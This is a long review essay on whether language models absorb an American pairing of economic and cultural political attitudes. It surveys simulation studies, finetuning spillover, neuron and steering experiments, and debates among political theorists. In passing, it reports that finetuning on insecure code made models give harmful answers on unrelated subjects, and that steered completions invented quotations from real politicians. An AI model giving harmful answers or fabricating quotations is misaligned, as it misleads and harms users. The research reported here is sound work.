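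Models do better when researchers ask them directly which attitudes go together. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell (2025) asked 376 American adults how far they agreed with 64 statements on subjects such as climate change, guns and the economy. They then gave GPT-4o a person's answer to one statement and asked it to predict the same person's answer to another. They repeated this for every pair of statements and every possible answer, using 20,160 prompts, to get an estimated correlation for each pair.

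The estimates correlated with the real figures at 0.77. Similar wording might explain some of this success, since two statements about guns are obviously related, but the correlation was still 0.72 when Ma and Powell kept only pairs of statements with dissimilar meanings. GPT-4o had evidently learned much of the social pattern that connects, for example, concern about climate change with support for gun control.

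GPT-4o also greatly exaggerated that pattern. The real correlations ranged from −0.65 to 0.76, with most near the middle, while its estimates clustered near −1 and 1. This resembles Simulation B in the invented example, where the links mostly run in the right direction but are far too strong.

The study covers only Americans. Ma and Powell's description of the prompt doesn't mention a country, so GPT-4o may have treated American associations as the default. But the statements were adapted from American polls, which could also have suggested an American setting. Repeating the experiment with a named country would help separate these explanations.

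### Correlations outside the United States

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared correlation matrices using the World Values Survey, the main source of Malka and colleagues' country figures. The researchers tested Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, with personas for ten groups: Americans, Germans, Latin Americans, people from the Middle East, men, women, liberals, conservatives and two age groups. They also tested OpinionGPT, a set of Phi-3 versions finetuned on Reddit posts from communities such as AskAGerman. Each version answered 193 questions 500 times.

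Comparing the models' correlations against the survey's gave scores of 0.16 for persona prompting and 0.09 for finetuning. Two random halves of the real survey, compared with each other, scored 0.999. Grouping the questions into twelve broad topics raised the persona score to 0.24 but lowered the finetuned score to −0.02.

Finetuning on a group's own writing brought the model's average answers closer to the survey's but did not reproduce the bundle. Finetuning a model on Polish text may therefore not give it Polish politics. But Phi-3 is far less capable than current models, and the Reddit posts may not represent the groups well.

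These correlations also differ from the ones that define a country's bundle. Williams and colleagues calculated them across the average answers of the ten groups, while Malka and colleagues calculated theirs across individuals within each country. If Germans on average are more liberal on sexuality and more supportive of redistribution than people in the Middle East, the two attitudes will seem connected across the group averages even if they are unrelated among Germans. Economic values are one of the twelve topics, but Williams and colleagues don't report their link with cultural values separately.

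In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) calculated correlations between survey answers across individuals in the United States, Britain, Germany, Czechia, Iran and China. Four small open models answered 143 questions without personas, and Libovický treated each conversation as one respondent. The correlation matrices of any two countries were between 0.64 and 0.95 apart, while the models' matrices were between 1.17 and 2.13 away from the American one. Mistral's average answers came closest to those of Americans, but its matrix was still 1.62 away from theirs.

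Even countries as different as the United States and Iran resemble each other more closely in this respect than these models resemble Americans. But without personas, repeated conversations differ only because of random word choices, and there is little reason to expect those differences to match the differences between people. The results are better evidence that relying on averages is risky than of whose bundle the models hold.

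In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared simulated respondents with a sample from Lithuania, a post-communist country, and checked whether answers grouped together in the same way. According to Bang and colleagues, a statistical formula without any language model did as well as the best simulated respondents. Asking the questions in English instead of Lithuanian changed the simulated answers only a little (the two versions had a correlation of 0.89). The questionnaires don't cover the link between economic and cultural attitudes, so they can't show whether the models would reverse it.

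### How a scale can reverse the sign

Some simulations get political divisions backwards because the prompt doesn't say which end of the left-right scale is left, not because the model applies an American bundle. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) simulated 1,991 Chileans, 843 French people and 434 Brazilians who had made repeated choices between pairs of policy proposals. The prompts named the country and year, used the local language, and gave each person's age, sex and position on a left-right scale, with the position shown only as an unlabelled number.

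For each proposal, the researchers calculated the difference in support between left-wing and right-wing people. They then correlated the differences in the real populations with those in the simulated ones. With Qwen3-32B, the correlation for Chile was −0.44, so the simulated left tended to favour what the real right favoured.

Adding the Spanish words for "extreme left" and "extreme right" to the ends of the scale raised the figure to 0.41. The same change raised it from 0.49 to 0.83 in France and from 0.41 to 0.77 in Brazil. When the researchers swapped the order of the proposals, the labels again improved the match in all three countries.

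This is the best evidence that a prompt can restore the right sign, but the country cue wasn't responsible, because the original prompt already placed the person in Chile and still produced the wrong sign. Even after the correction, the left-right differences in the simulated Chilean population were about 2.7 times as large as the real ones.

The measure also doesn't separate economic proposals from cultural ones. And Chile's right-left structure is much like that of the United States, so a model could be accurate about Chile by using American associations.

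Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, found a similar problem using the European Social Survey. Wang had two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, answer 42 questions as 685 simulated people in each of thirty countries. On whether gay people should be free to live as they wish, Qwen's average answers ranked the countries in nearly the reverse of their true order, with a correlation of −0.82 between simulated and real averages.

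For that question, a low number means agreement, but the prompt gave only the range from 1 to 5. Ten of the eleven questions on which Qwen ranked the countries backwards had scales that ran in the opposite direction to the question. To test whether this was the cause, Wang labeled the two ends of the scale in words. Adding the country's name had made the rankings worse on such questions, but with the labels it improved them on eight of the ten questions in the main comparison.

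A misread scale would also distort a bundle, just as a survey question does when people in one country understand it in reverse. Suppose a model has learned that opponents of gay rights in Hungary tend to favour redistribution. If it reads the scale correctly for redistribution but backwards for gay rights, its simulated Hungarians will show a right-left structure. A researcher might then blame American training data when the questionnaire is at fault. If the model misread both scales, the two reversals would cancel out and hide the problem.

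### National averages without individuals

When Wang told Qwen only a person's sex and age, the simulated national averages barely correlated with the real ones (median correlation of −0.03 across the 42 questions). Adding the country's name raised the median to 0.52. Adding more personal detail, including income, education and political leanings, did not consistently improve the results.

The model did use the country's name, since its averages matched the respondents' real country less well when the prompt named a false country than when it named none. But averaging the survey results from neighbouring countries ranked the countries about as well as the model did, and estimated the level of opinion much more accurately.

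The simulation roughly matched what people in a country such as Hungary think overall, but it almost completely failed to predict how individuals there differ. Within a country, the median correlation between a person's real answer and the simulated one was at most 0.03, while an ordinary statistical model using five personal characteristics reached 0.21. When Wang ran the simulation again, about 95 per cent of the variation that Qwen produced within countries was random.

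A national average doesn't show how views go together within a country. Moving every simulated Hungarian the same distance towards tradition and redistribution changes both averages but leaves the correlation between the two views unchanged. A model could therefore match every country's average and still give all of them an American bundle, or no bundle at all. Wang's questions cover both income differences and gay rights, but the study never correlates the answers.

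*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) measured how much disagreement remains when models simulate survey answers. It used World Values Survey data from twelve countries: Australia, Bangladesh, Brazil, Britain, China, Ethiopia, Germany, Indonesia, Kenya, the Netherlands, Nigeria and the United States. Ziaei tested eleven existing models and five versions finetuned on survey answers. For each country and question, Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the simulated answers, a measure of their spread, by that of the real ones.

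Before any training as an assistant, Llama 3.1 70B gave answers with 122 per cent of the spread of people's answers. After the first stage of that training, the spread was 59 per cent of people's. Tulu 3, an assistant built from the same model, predicted individual answers best after Ziaei finetuned it on survey data, but its overall spread fell to 50 per cent of people's. Its spread was 70 to 87 per cent of people's in the five Western countries, 60 per cent in China and only 11 per cent in Nigeria. Raising the temperature to 1 barely changed the overall spread.

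This version of Tulu gave the same answer, "never justifiable", for all 1,544 simulated people when asked whether a man can be justified in beating his wife. The real average in Kenya was 3.44 on a scale where 1 means never. Because the simulated answers don't vary, they can't correlate with answers on other issues, so this issue can't be part of a bundle in any simulated country. Ziaei tested the spread and accuracy of answers, not their correlations, and used the economic questions only for training.

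Stereotyping can also exaggerate the differences between groups. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found that political leaning explains about 1.5 per cent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 per cent among simulated Americans. When they simulated respondents in sixty-three countries, all four models they tested predicted individual answers 11 to 22 percentage points less accurately than a simple statistical baseline.

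This helps explain why the American simulations showed too much constraint while the individuals in Wang's European ones were nearly random. A prompt that identifies someone as a strong Republican gives a model a well-known type to imitate. Wang's prompts gave a position on a numbered left-right scale and referred to parties only in general terms, which may have given the small models much less to imitate. Describing someone as a Law and Justice voter might produce Poles as rigidly consistent as the simulated Republicans, though their bundle could be quite different.

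### What models have learned and what they do by default

A persona may also fail to bring out information that a model has. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, asked four models 101 World Values Survey questions for thirteen combinations of language and country. They either told the model to answer as a person from the country or asked it to predict how such a person would answer. For GPT-5.4, playing the person closed about 9 per cent of the gap between its ordinary English answers and the real national answers, while predicting the person's answers closed about 21 per cent.

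GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better when asked to predict answers than when asked to role-play in all thirteen cases, and Qwen3-235B did better in eleven. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about equally well either way. Translating the question without naming a country hardly helped, and for three of the four models it moved the answers slightly further from those of people who speak the language. This counts against the idea that a model automatically adopts local opinions when someone writes to it in another language. The comparison covers only overall answers to single questions, so translation could still change how answers to different questions are related.

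Other evidence suggests that models have learned about national differences. *The Culture Within* (2026) examined the internal numbers that three open models calculate when a prompt names a country. Countries with similar survey answers tended to produce similar numbers, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.44 after the researchers removed the effect of geography.

When no country is named, models tend to give Western answers, though not always American ones. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that the answers models gave as a "typical person" placed them among Catholic European countries on a map of cultural values. Naming a country moved them only part of the way to its real position. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found that models from both Chinese and American companies gave answers closer to American participants' than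 to Chinese participants'. Both studies compare positions on issues, but a model can give Western answers without linking them the way Westerners do.

None of these cross-national studies tests whether a model can reverse the link between economics and culture on request. Ma and Powell's method could test this with a small change. A researcher would ask a model to predict the views on abortion of two Poles, one who wants a larger welfare state and one who wants a smaller one, then do the same for two Americans. Every scale would need labels at both ends. If the model predicted that the pro-welfare Pole would be more traditional than the other Pole, and the pro-welfare American less traditional than the other American, it would have learned both bundles. American-looking spillover on questions about Poland would then reflect which bundle the model uses by default.

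## Where in training would a bundle come from?

If American-looking spillover is a model's default, something in its training must have set that default. Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. In post-training, the developer uses example conversations and ratings of the model's answers to turn it into an assistant. Graham and colleagues did their economics finetuning after both stages.

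A bundle could enter at several points. The pretraining text may contain a lot of American partisan argument, or it may come mostly from people in any country who care about politics. Post-training may tie some views together while teaching the model to be helpful. Finetuning may lead the model to infer what sort of person would write the examples and answer other questions as that person would. These explanations are compatible, since finetuning can only bring out associations that the model learned earlier.

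### Who writes about politics

A survey counts each person once, but in a collection of text people count in proportion to how much they write. Suppose a fifth of a population follows politics closely, and its economic and cultural views correlate at 0.4. Among everyone else the correlation is −0.05. If the two groups have the same average views and the same spread, the correlation for the whole population is

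0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × (−0.05) = 0.04

Now suppose the engaged fifth writes 90 per cent of the political text. Weighting people by what they write gives

0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × (−0.05) ≈ 0.36

These figures are invented, but they show how a model could learn a much tighter bundle of opinions than appears in any survey. That might help explain why economics training shifted GPT-4.1's other opinions so much.

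The engaged-writers hypothesis explains the strength of a bundle better than its direction. If the people who write about politics in some country mostly combine free markets with liberal culture, the same weighting would strengthen that combination. Explaining a shift towards Carol's views in particular requires a second hypothesis, such as that a large share of the training text is American.

The best available evidence on engaged writers is indirect. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 models with American legislators, Supreme Court justices and voters. Many models looked moderate overall because their strong positions cancelled out. A model could be to the left of committed Democrats on some issues and to the right of committed Republicans on others. Most models were about as inconsistent across issues as the median voter.

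A model that had absorbed the views of committed partisans should have been more consistent than that. But a model's initial positions don't determine how they shift together during finetuning. A model with mixed opinions could still move to the right on all of them after free-market finetuning.

### The same neurons for every topic

Zhang and colleagues looked inside models for the parts that carry spillover. They tested two models from the American company Meta, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, and two from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B. They trained the models on Chen and colleagues' partisan answers about crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science.

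For each topic, the researchers finetuned one copy of a model on left-leaning answers and another on right-leaning ones. They then ran both copies on the same text and recorded the activation of every neuron in certain layers. A neuron is a small unit that calculates one number at each word, and its activation is that number. Each neuron *i* received a score:

Sᵢ = √[average of (activation in right copy − activation in left copy)²]

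The two copies differ only in the politics of their training answers, so a high score means that a neuron's activity depends on those politics. Zhang and colleagues kept the top 5 per cent of neurons for each topic. They called a neuron "general" if it made the list for all six topics, and "topic-specific" if it made the list for only some.

General neurons made up about 4.35 per cent of the total and topic-specific ones about 0.65 per cent, so roughly 87 per cent of the neurons selected for any one topic were also selected for the other five.

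To check that these neurons affect what a model writes, the researchers copied the neurons' activations from a right-leaning model into the original model as it answered. Copying activations of the general neurons moved answers to the right across topics, while copying those of neurons specific to one topic mainly moved answers on that topic.

Finally, they repeated the right-leaning finetuning with the general neurons frozen, so that training could not change them. They scored each topic from −1, if all answers leaned left, to 1, if all leaned right, and measured spillover as the typical change (root mean square) in score on the five topics outside the training data. A change of 0.68 means a net shift of about 34 answers in every hundred from one side to the other. The table shows the results of training on the economy.

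| Model | Ordinary finetuning | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.682 | 0.439 | 0.717 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.521 | 0.283 | 0.503 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.626 | 0.267 | 0.618 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.644 | 0.383 | 0.571 |

Freezing the general neurons reduced spillover in every model, while answers on the trained topic still shifted about as far as usual. Zhang and colleagues report an average reduction of 20 per cent. Their published scores imply a larger reduction, 33 to 40 per cent of ordinary spillover, depending on the model.

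More than half of the spillover therefore remained on average. When the researchers froze more neurons by raising the cut-off from 5 to 25 per cent, economic spillover in Llama-3.1-8B went back up to 0.624, even though the larger set contains all the neurons in the smaller one. They attribute this to less precise selection. The result also suggests that finetuning can affect the other topics by more than one route.

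The Qwen results show that spillover doesn't depend on an American developer. But the training answers and test questions were in English, and the study scored every topic on one American left-right scale.

Shared neurons don't show which views go together either, because the score squares each difference and so loses its sign. A neuron that became more active with right-wing economics and less active with right-wing views on gender would still count as general. Two neurons can also carry two unrelated opinions, if one opinion raises both activations and the other opinion raises the first neuron's activation and lowers the second's. A model that had learned Marek's bundle could have as many general neurons as one that had learned Carol's.

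### A direction from Democrat to Republican

Looking at combinations of neurons avoids the problem of the missing sign. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, found a direction in this space that tracks the positions of US legislators from liberal to conservative. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, report that such a direction also works on texts that weren't used to find it.

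Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, found a similar direction in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The model had much more information about party than its answers revealed. When Tam asked it which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64 per cent of the time. Tam then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal numbers at the eighteenth of its 32 layers, and this classifier scored a randomly chosen Republican tweet higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one about 94 per cent of the time.

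Tam also tested whether the direction affects the model's writing. If *h* is the model's internal state and *w* is the partisan direction, the intervention replaces *h* with

h + αw

A positive α pushes the text towards Republicans and a negative one towards Democrats. Tam had the model complete a sentence about raising the minimum wage to $15. It cited the Economic Policy Institute on the benefits for low-paid workers when pushed left, and the Cato Institute on the cost to families when pushed right. Some completions contained invented quotations attributed to real politicians on the matching side.

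Steering didn't always change the model's position. The model opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way it was steered, but it quoted a Democratic senator when steered one way and medical associations when steered the other. The steering direction seems to represent each party's sources and manner as well as its policies.

Both studies define their direction by American politics, so they can't show that a model has no other political directions. Republicans and Democrats differ on both economics and culture, so a classifier that separates them will use both, even if the model represents economics and culture separately. The same method applied to Polish parties might find a direction that combines support for welfare with traditional values.

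A better test would find one direction from economic statements and another from cultural ones, then measure the angle between them. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) learns separate directions for different political dimensions, but it assumes that the dimensions don't overlap, which is what we need to test.

### Guessing who wrote the examples

A model that predicts text does better if it can work out what kind of person is writing. Finetuning on free-market answers may therefore change which kind of author, or persona, the model imitates. If *a* stands for a type of author, the persona account says that

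P(answer) = Σₐ P(answer | a) × P(a | training examples)

Suppose only two types of people write free-market answers: people like Carol, 90 per cent of whom favour longer prison sentences, and people like Marek, 20 per cent of whom do. If dry economics answers imply a 0.3 probability that the author is like Carol, the model should favour longer sentences 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41 per cent of the time. If a taste for country music implies a probability of 0.9, the figure rises to 83 per cent. On this account, the music answers had such a large effect because they left less doubt about the author.

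Some of the best evidence that tone matters comes from outside politics. Graham and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 on 100 food-safety questions with accurate answers written in the voice of a wellness magazine. They then scored the model's answers to other questions from 0 (scientific) to 1 (credulous). Scores rose by 0.48 on health questions and 0.46 on hiring questions. Training on accurate answers in a scientific voice made the model slightly less credulous. But the wellness voice also shifted answers to the control questions by 0.27, so part of the change was in manner rather than belief.

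The free-market model's more extreme answers also resemble those a contrarian professor might give. The model was receptive to race science when a question presented the subject academically, but it resisted conspiracy theories. A general shift to the right would probably have made it more receptive to both.

One result doesn't fit this account well. When the researchers told the original GPT-4.1 to be an economist who emphasises market efficiency, it adopted the tone strongly but changed its politics less coherently. If GPT-4.1 already linked that type of author to conservative views on crime, naming the type should have been enough to make it express them. Perhaps the economist it imitates on request is closer to Marek than the one it imitates after finetuning.

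Readers don't seem to draw such broad conclusions from economics. *Disagreement Spillovers* (2024) reports experiments in which showing people a stance on a tax reform or a trade treaty did little to change how they responded to an argument about abortion or transgender rights, though moral stances did affect how people responded to economic arguments. A model's spillover from economics to culture is therefore unlikely to come from imitating how readers change their minds, and more plausibly reflects what the model has learned about writers.

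Studies of a related problem support the persona account. Finetuning a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Graham and colleagues cite two 2026 studies. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* traced this effect to persona-like patterns inside the model, and Soligo and colleagues found that changing the whole persona is an easier solution for the model than changing only the trained behaviour. If the same is true of politics, training on economics could change a model's views on crime because adopting a whole persona takes less adjustment than learning economic opinions alone.

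### Concepts that overlap

Spillover could also occur without any imagined author. A model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores them as partly overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. Strengthening one concept then also strengthens those that overlap with it, an effect called interference.

Let *m* be the direction for favouring markets and *t* the direction for favouring tradition, both of length one. The product t·m measures how far they overlap, from −1 to 1. If finetuning pushes the internal state *h* a distance *k* towards markets, the new reading for tradition is

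t·(h + km) = t·h + k(t·m)

If the overlap is 0.3, each unit of movement towards markets adds 0.3 units towards tradition. In this simplified picture, the overlap equals the spillover slope.

The overlaps may come from the training data. Graham and colleagues cite *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), which one of them co-wrote, for the finding that correlations in the training data determine which concepts interfere. If free-market arguments and calls for tough sentencing often appear together in the text, their directions may end up close. A model trained on American commentary would then have a different geometry from one trained on Polish commentary.

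The two accounts differ most clearly on tone. Training on chatty answers produced a weaker shift on crime, which favours the persona account, although the forced-choice test showed no such weakening. But models also represent writing style, and the direction for a style could overlap with political ones, and a persona might be little more than a cluster of overlapping directions.

Graham and colleagues don't identify the cause, but they suggest looking for a single persona inside the finetuned model that accounts for the whole shift. If researchers found one, they could suppress it and see whether the model kept its new economic views while its answers on crime returned to normal.

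### What assistant training adds

Post-training can also give a model political preferences. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven models before and after post-training. They described disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They then swapped the countries' roles, so that a model wouldn't seem biased against a country just because it sided against aggressors.

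Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 showed no significant preference for or against China before post-training, but favoured China with odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards. In six of the seven before-and-after pairs, post-training moved the model in the direction associated with its developer's country or region, which for Western developers meant away from China. The exception was Yi, a Chinese model that became less favourable to China.

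Six out of seven could still be due to chance (p = 0.125 on a simple sign test), and only Qwen ended up clearly on China's side. Bladon and Bent also can't rule out that the raw pretrained models already had preferences that the test didn't detect. Such models are poor at answering questionnaires, and post-training may have made an existing preference easier to measure.

A company might deliberately train a model to favour its own country, but few would have a reason to teach it that people who support low taxes also want long prison sentences. If post-training creates a political bundle, it more likely does so by accident. For example, raters may prefer answers with a polite, progressive manner, and the model may then treat departures from it as signs of a conservative author.

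Researchers could test this by running the economics finetuning on the same model at different stages of training. Bladon and Bent recommend models such as OLMo, whose developers release intermediate versions. If finetuning on free-market answers moved the pretrained model to the right on culture before post-training, the link would have to come from the pretraining text. If the shift appeared only in the assistant version, post-training would be the more likely source.

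### Language and country of origin

If a bundle comes from text, models that learned from similar text should share it, whoever built them. Amayuelas and colleagues tested something close to this with 11 models from five countries, 16 languages and 14 topics. For each combination, they had the model write passages in favour of a position, against it, and neutrally, then measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides.

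The prompt's language had much more effect than the choice of model. Of the variation that followed a consistent pattern, 62 per cent involved language, 26 per cent came from the topic alone, and 12 per cent involved the model. The models also shared much of the pattern, since the average of ten predicted the eleventh fairly well (mean correlation 0.61). This suggests a common source, such as the text available in each language. But all the models received the same translated prompts, so the wording of the translations could also explain it.

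Most of the effect of language depended on the topic rather than being a uniform shift to the left or right, so two languages could be far apart on democracy and close together on another issue. The pattern matched differences in cultural values between societies no better than chance, which is further evidence against the idea that a prompt in Polish makes a model adopt Polish politics. By contrast, *We're Cooked!* (Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Walker and Timoneda in which GPT models gave more conservative answers in the languages of more conservative societies.

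These effects are small next to those of phrasing. The consistent pattern accounted for only 12 per cent of the variation, and the rest came from differences between passages the same model wrote on the same topic in the same language. The measure also ignores which side is left-wing, and the analysis didn't test whether positions on different topics moved together. A change of language could therefore rearrange a bundle without this study detecting it.

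In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl and colleagues (2026) prompted models in six languages. According to Amayuelas and colleagues, the study found that the models' ideology differed by the region where their developers are based and by the language of the prompt.

Gorovaia and colleagues found that models shared some associations and differed by origin in others. They asked eight American, Chinese and French models to translate recipes into the language of an unnamed "enemy", "aggressor", "coloniser" or "neighbour". Russian was the most common choice other than English across almost all models and wordings, and no model defaulted to its own developer's language. The Chinese models made similar choices to one another, but GPT-5's choices were closer to theirs than to the other American models' choices.

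A Chinese model also shows evidence of an American default. *The Culture Within* tested Llama, Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen on everyday social norms, such as when to open a gift. When the prompt named no country, the models' advice matched the norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of other countries. Naming the United States changed the models' internal state less than naming any other country did, which suggests that it was already their default. Gift-giving is very different from tax policy, but a model that defaults to an American setting for one may well do so for the other.

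### The untested combination

None of the spillover experiments described so far finetuned a model on economics in a language other than English and then scored its economic and cultural views separately, and none did so in English with a Chinese-built model. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen on economics, but they used English answers and a single left-right scale. Graham and colleagues used a German voting test, but they gave it to OpenAI models they had trained in English.

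An experiment with Qwen could fill much of this gap. Researchers would finetune one copy on free-market answers in Chinese, one on the same answers in English, and a balanced control in each language. They would then test every copy in both languages, scoring support for markets, nationalism and traditional values separately. Chinese supporters of markets tend to be less nationalistic, while American conservatives tend to be more so. If, compared with the controls, the Chinese answers made Qwen less nationalistic and the English answers made it more nationalistic, the bundle would depend on the language of the training text. If both made it more nationalistic, the American pattern would have appeared despite the change of developer and language.

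## Is there a good reason for these views to go together, and does it matter if a model assumes so?

Carol, the hypothetical conservative, thinks her views on tax and prison sentences follow from one principle. If they do, a model that becomes more conservative on crime after free-market finetuning may be generalizing reasonably from its training data. But if only party loyalty connects the two views, the model is reproducing a pairing that happened to arise in politics. Writers on political ideas have argued for decades about whether such views belong together, mostly in the United States context.

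### One principle underneath

In *A Conflict of Visions* (1987), the conservative American economist Thomas Sowell begins by observing that people who disagree about military spending also tend to disagree about drug laws, monetary policy and foreign aid. He writes that "the same familiar faces can be found glaring at each other" on issue after issue (quoted in Stewart 1987, *Book Review*).

Sowell traces this to two beliefs about human nature. In what he calls the constrained vision, people will always have limited sympathy for others and limited knowledge. They therefore need institutions that give them good incentives and draw on more knowledge than any one person has. Markets and long-standing traditions both do this, which would explain why Carol defends both. In the unconstrained vision, people can improve morally and reason their way directly to good policies. Sowell places Adam Smith,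 Edmund Burke and Milton Friedman on the constrained side, and the philosophers John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin closer to the unconstrained side.

The reviewer in The New York Review of Books objects that Sowell has misread his opponents. Like Sowell, Rawls assumes that resources are limited and that people are not altruists. Dworkin defends individual rights because people tend to undervalue the interests of those they disapprove of. Both share much of Sowell's pessimism about human nature but reach liberal conclusions because they disagree with conservatives about what a society owes its members. A supporter of Poland's Law and Justice party could start from the same constrained vision and conclude that selfish people need both a church to guide them and a state that makes them help pay for other people's children.

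The linguist George Lakoff argues that these views go together because people think of the nation as a family, and conservatives and progressives have different families in mind. In *Understanding Trump* (2016), he recalls that he came to this idea by asking what opposing abortion has to do with owning guns. In the conservative "strict father" family, a father punishes disobedience so that his children become disciplined. On this view, disciplined people prosper, so poor people must lack discipline and deserve their poverty. Progressives think of a "nurturant parent" instead. Lakoff's theory is one of the few that directly connect Carol's views on welfare with her views on prison.

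But a strict father may also provide for his family, and a voter who thinks of the state as such a father could want both an abortion ban and generous child benefits. Lakoff also holds that many people apply both family models, each to different issues. Some union members, for example, are strict fathers at home but hold progressive views on other matters. This is realistic, but it makes the theory hard to test, because almost any combination of views would fit it.

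*Parenting and Politics* tested a simpler version of Lakoff's theory in two studies. Restrictive parenting predicted conservatism, but nurturant parenting did not predict liberalism. These studies test the theory only indirectly, because it is about the kind of family people have in mind, which may differ from the one they grew up in.

### Loyalty instead of principle

The historian Hyrum Lewis and the political scientist Verlan Lewis reject the search for a unifying principle in *The Myth of Left and Right* (2023). They think people first join a political tribe because of family, friends or one issue they care about, then adopt its other positions, and finally invent a principle that seems to unite them. In the book's conclusion, they write that "social conformism is the best answer" to why people share so many unrelated views (quoted in Zeringue 2023, *Verlan Lewis & Hyrum Lewis's "The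 Myth of Left and Right"*). The Washington Examiner's *Busting the myth of Left and Right* lists some of the principles they consider and dismiss, such as equality against hierarchy and compassion against greed.

Hyrum Lewis (2020), in *Our Big Fight Over Nothing*, compares two theories of why people hold these views together, a shared principle and loyalty to a tribe. If a principle connected the views, people who had never learned what "left" and "right" mean should still hold matching positions. Lewis cites research by Jason Weeden and Rob Kurzban in which people's views fitted the pattern only after they had learned it. If people held the views out of loyalty, they should change their positions when their tribe does. Lewis says American conservatives did this when, within a decade, they went from strongly supporting free trade to strongly opposing it, and from caring a great deal about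 a politician's character to hardly caring about it.

The economist Bryan Caplan asked whether loyalty might explain 85 per cent of the pattern and principle the other 15. Verlan Lewis replied that the single-principle theory is no more 15 per cent true than the theory that the Sun goes round the Earth. But he accepts that particular positions can be logically linked. For example, someone who favours free markets at home has a reason to favour free trade abroad. He argues that this pair of views does not belong to any one political tribe, since both English liberals in the mid-nineteenth century and American conservatives in the mid-twentieth held them.

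A review in Public Discourse notes that before Ronald Reagan's presidency, most evangelicals and conservative Catholics who took part in politics were Democrats, and many liked government intervention in the economy. They changed parties over abortion, school prayer and education. If loyalty came first, they should have stayed and changed their minds about abortion. They took up free-market economics after the switch, when Christian leaders and publications argued that it encouraged personal responsibility. In this case, people held to their convictions on the issues they cared about most and adopted their other views out of loyalty, with some help from argument. That explanation seems more plausible than either theory alone.

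In other countries, traditional views more often go with support for state protection than with support for free markets. We wouldn't expect that if one principle tied free markets to tradition everywhere. Party loyalty can't explain everything either, because people in post-communist countries who pay little attention to politics also tend to combine tradition with state protection.

### Joshi's challenge to partisans

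In *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* (2020), Joshi argues that people who notice they agree with their party about everything should become less sure of their views. The paper lists nine claims, on subjects such as abortion, carbon taxes, the minimum wage and gun control. Joshi considers most of them "orthogonal", meaning that a position on one doesn't commit anyone to a position on another.

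Americans' answers to them cluster all the same. In a survey of 406 people recruited online, support for raising the minimum wage correlated at 0.44 with the belief that police unfairly target African Americans. One underlying dimension accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in all nine answers. Joshi's argument runs as follows:

1. Two political camps give opposite answers to many orthogonal questions.
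2. If a partisan is justified in taking her own side's answer every time, her side must be reliable on those questions.
3. The other side must then be "anti-reliable", or wrong much more often than chance.
4. It is hard to find a plausible way of forming beliefs that would make a large group consistently wrong about unrelated matters.
5. It is therefore more likely that something other than the truth explains both clusters, and the partisan should be less confident.

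The fourth step is the most open to dispute. Ignorance alone can't make people anti-reliable, because someone who guessed the answers to nine yes-or-no questions would get four or five right on average, and would get all nine wrong only once in 512 attempts.

A single mistake can cause many related errors, as when an engineer uses the wrong figure for the Moon's gravity and gets every landing calculation wrong. Questions linked in this way are not orthogonal. Joshi exempts libertarians and Marxists for the same reason, since they may derive their views from one principle. He also exempts people who combine the two sides' views.

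Carol might claim the same exemption, but Joshi doubts that the usual principles settle enough issues. For example, two people may both give priority to the worst off and still disagree about the minimum wage, because economists disagree about whether it puts poor people out of work. If Carol needs five principles to cover nine issues, she still has to explain why her opponents are wrong about all five.

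Joshi thinks the most promising reply comes from moral psychology. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that conservatives respond to loyalty, authority and sanctity much more than liberals do. This difference could make conservatives wrong on many issues if those concerns lead people astray, or liberals wrong on many issues if the concerns reveal moral truths. A partisan who used this reply would have to defend one side's moral outlook. Joshi also questions Haidt's evidence. For example, one item in Haidt's questionnaire asks whether chastity is an important virtue, which would detect a conservative's sense of sanctity but miss a liberal's feelings about nature.

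### Can a whole side be wrong at once?

In *Interthematic Polarization*, Dellsén gives a simpler explanation, that one side could be wrong about many things because its members rely on the same misleading evidence. Someone who trusts a bad news source may be wrong about both climate change and vaccines without having any unusual psychology.

Dellsén also argues that people can reasonably carry distrust from one issue to another. If Carol thinks a neighbour is wrong about climate change, she has some reason to suspect that he reasons badly or chooses poor sources, and so to discount what he says about vaccines. When many people do this, their views on unrelated issues become correlated even though each person is reasonable.

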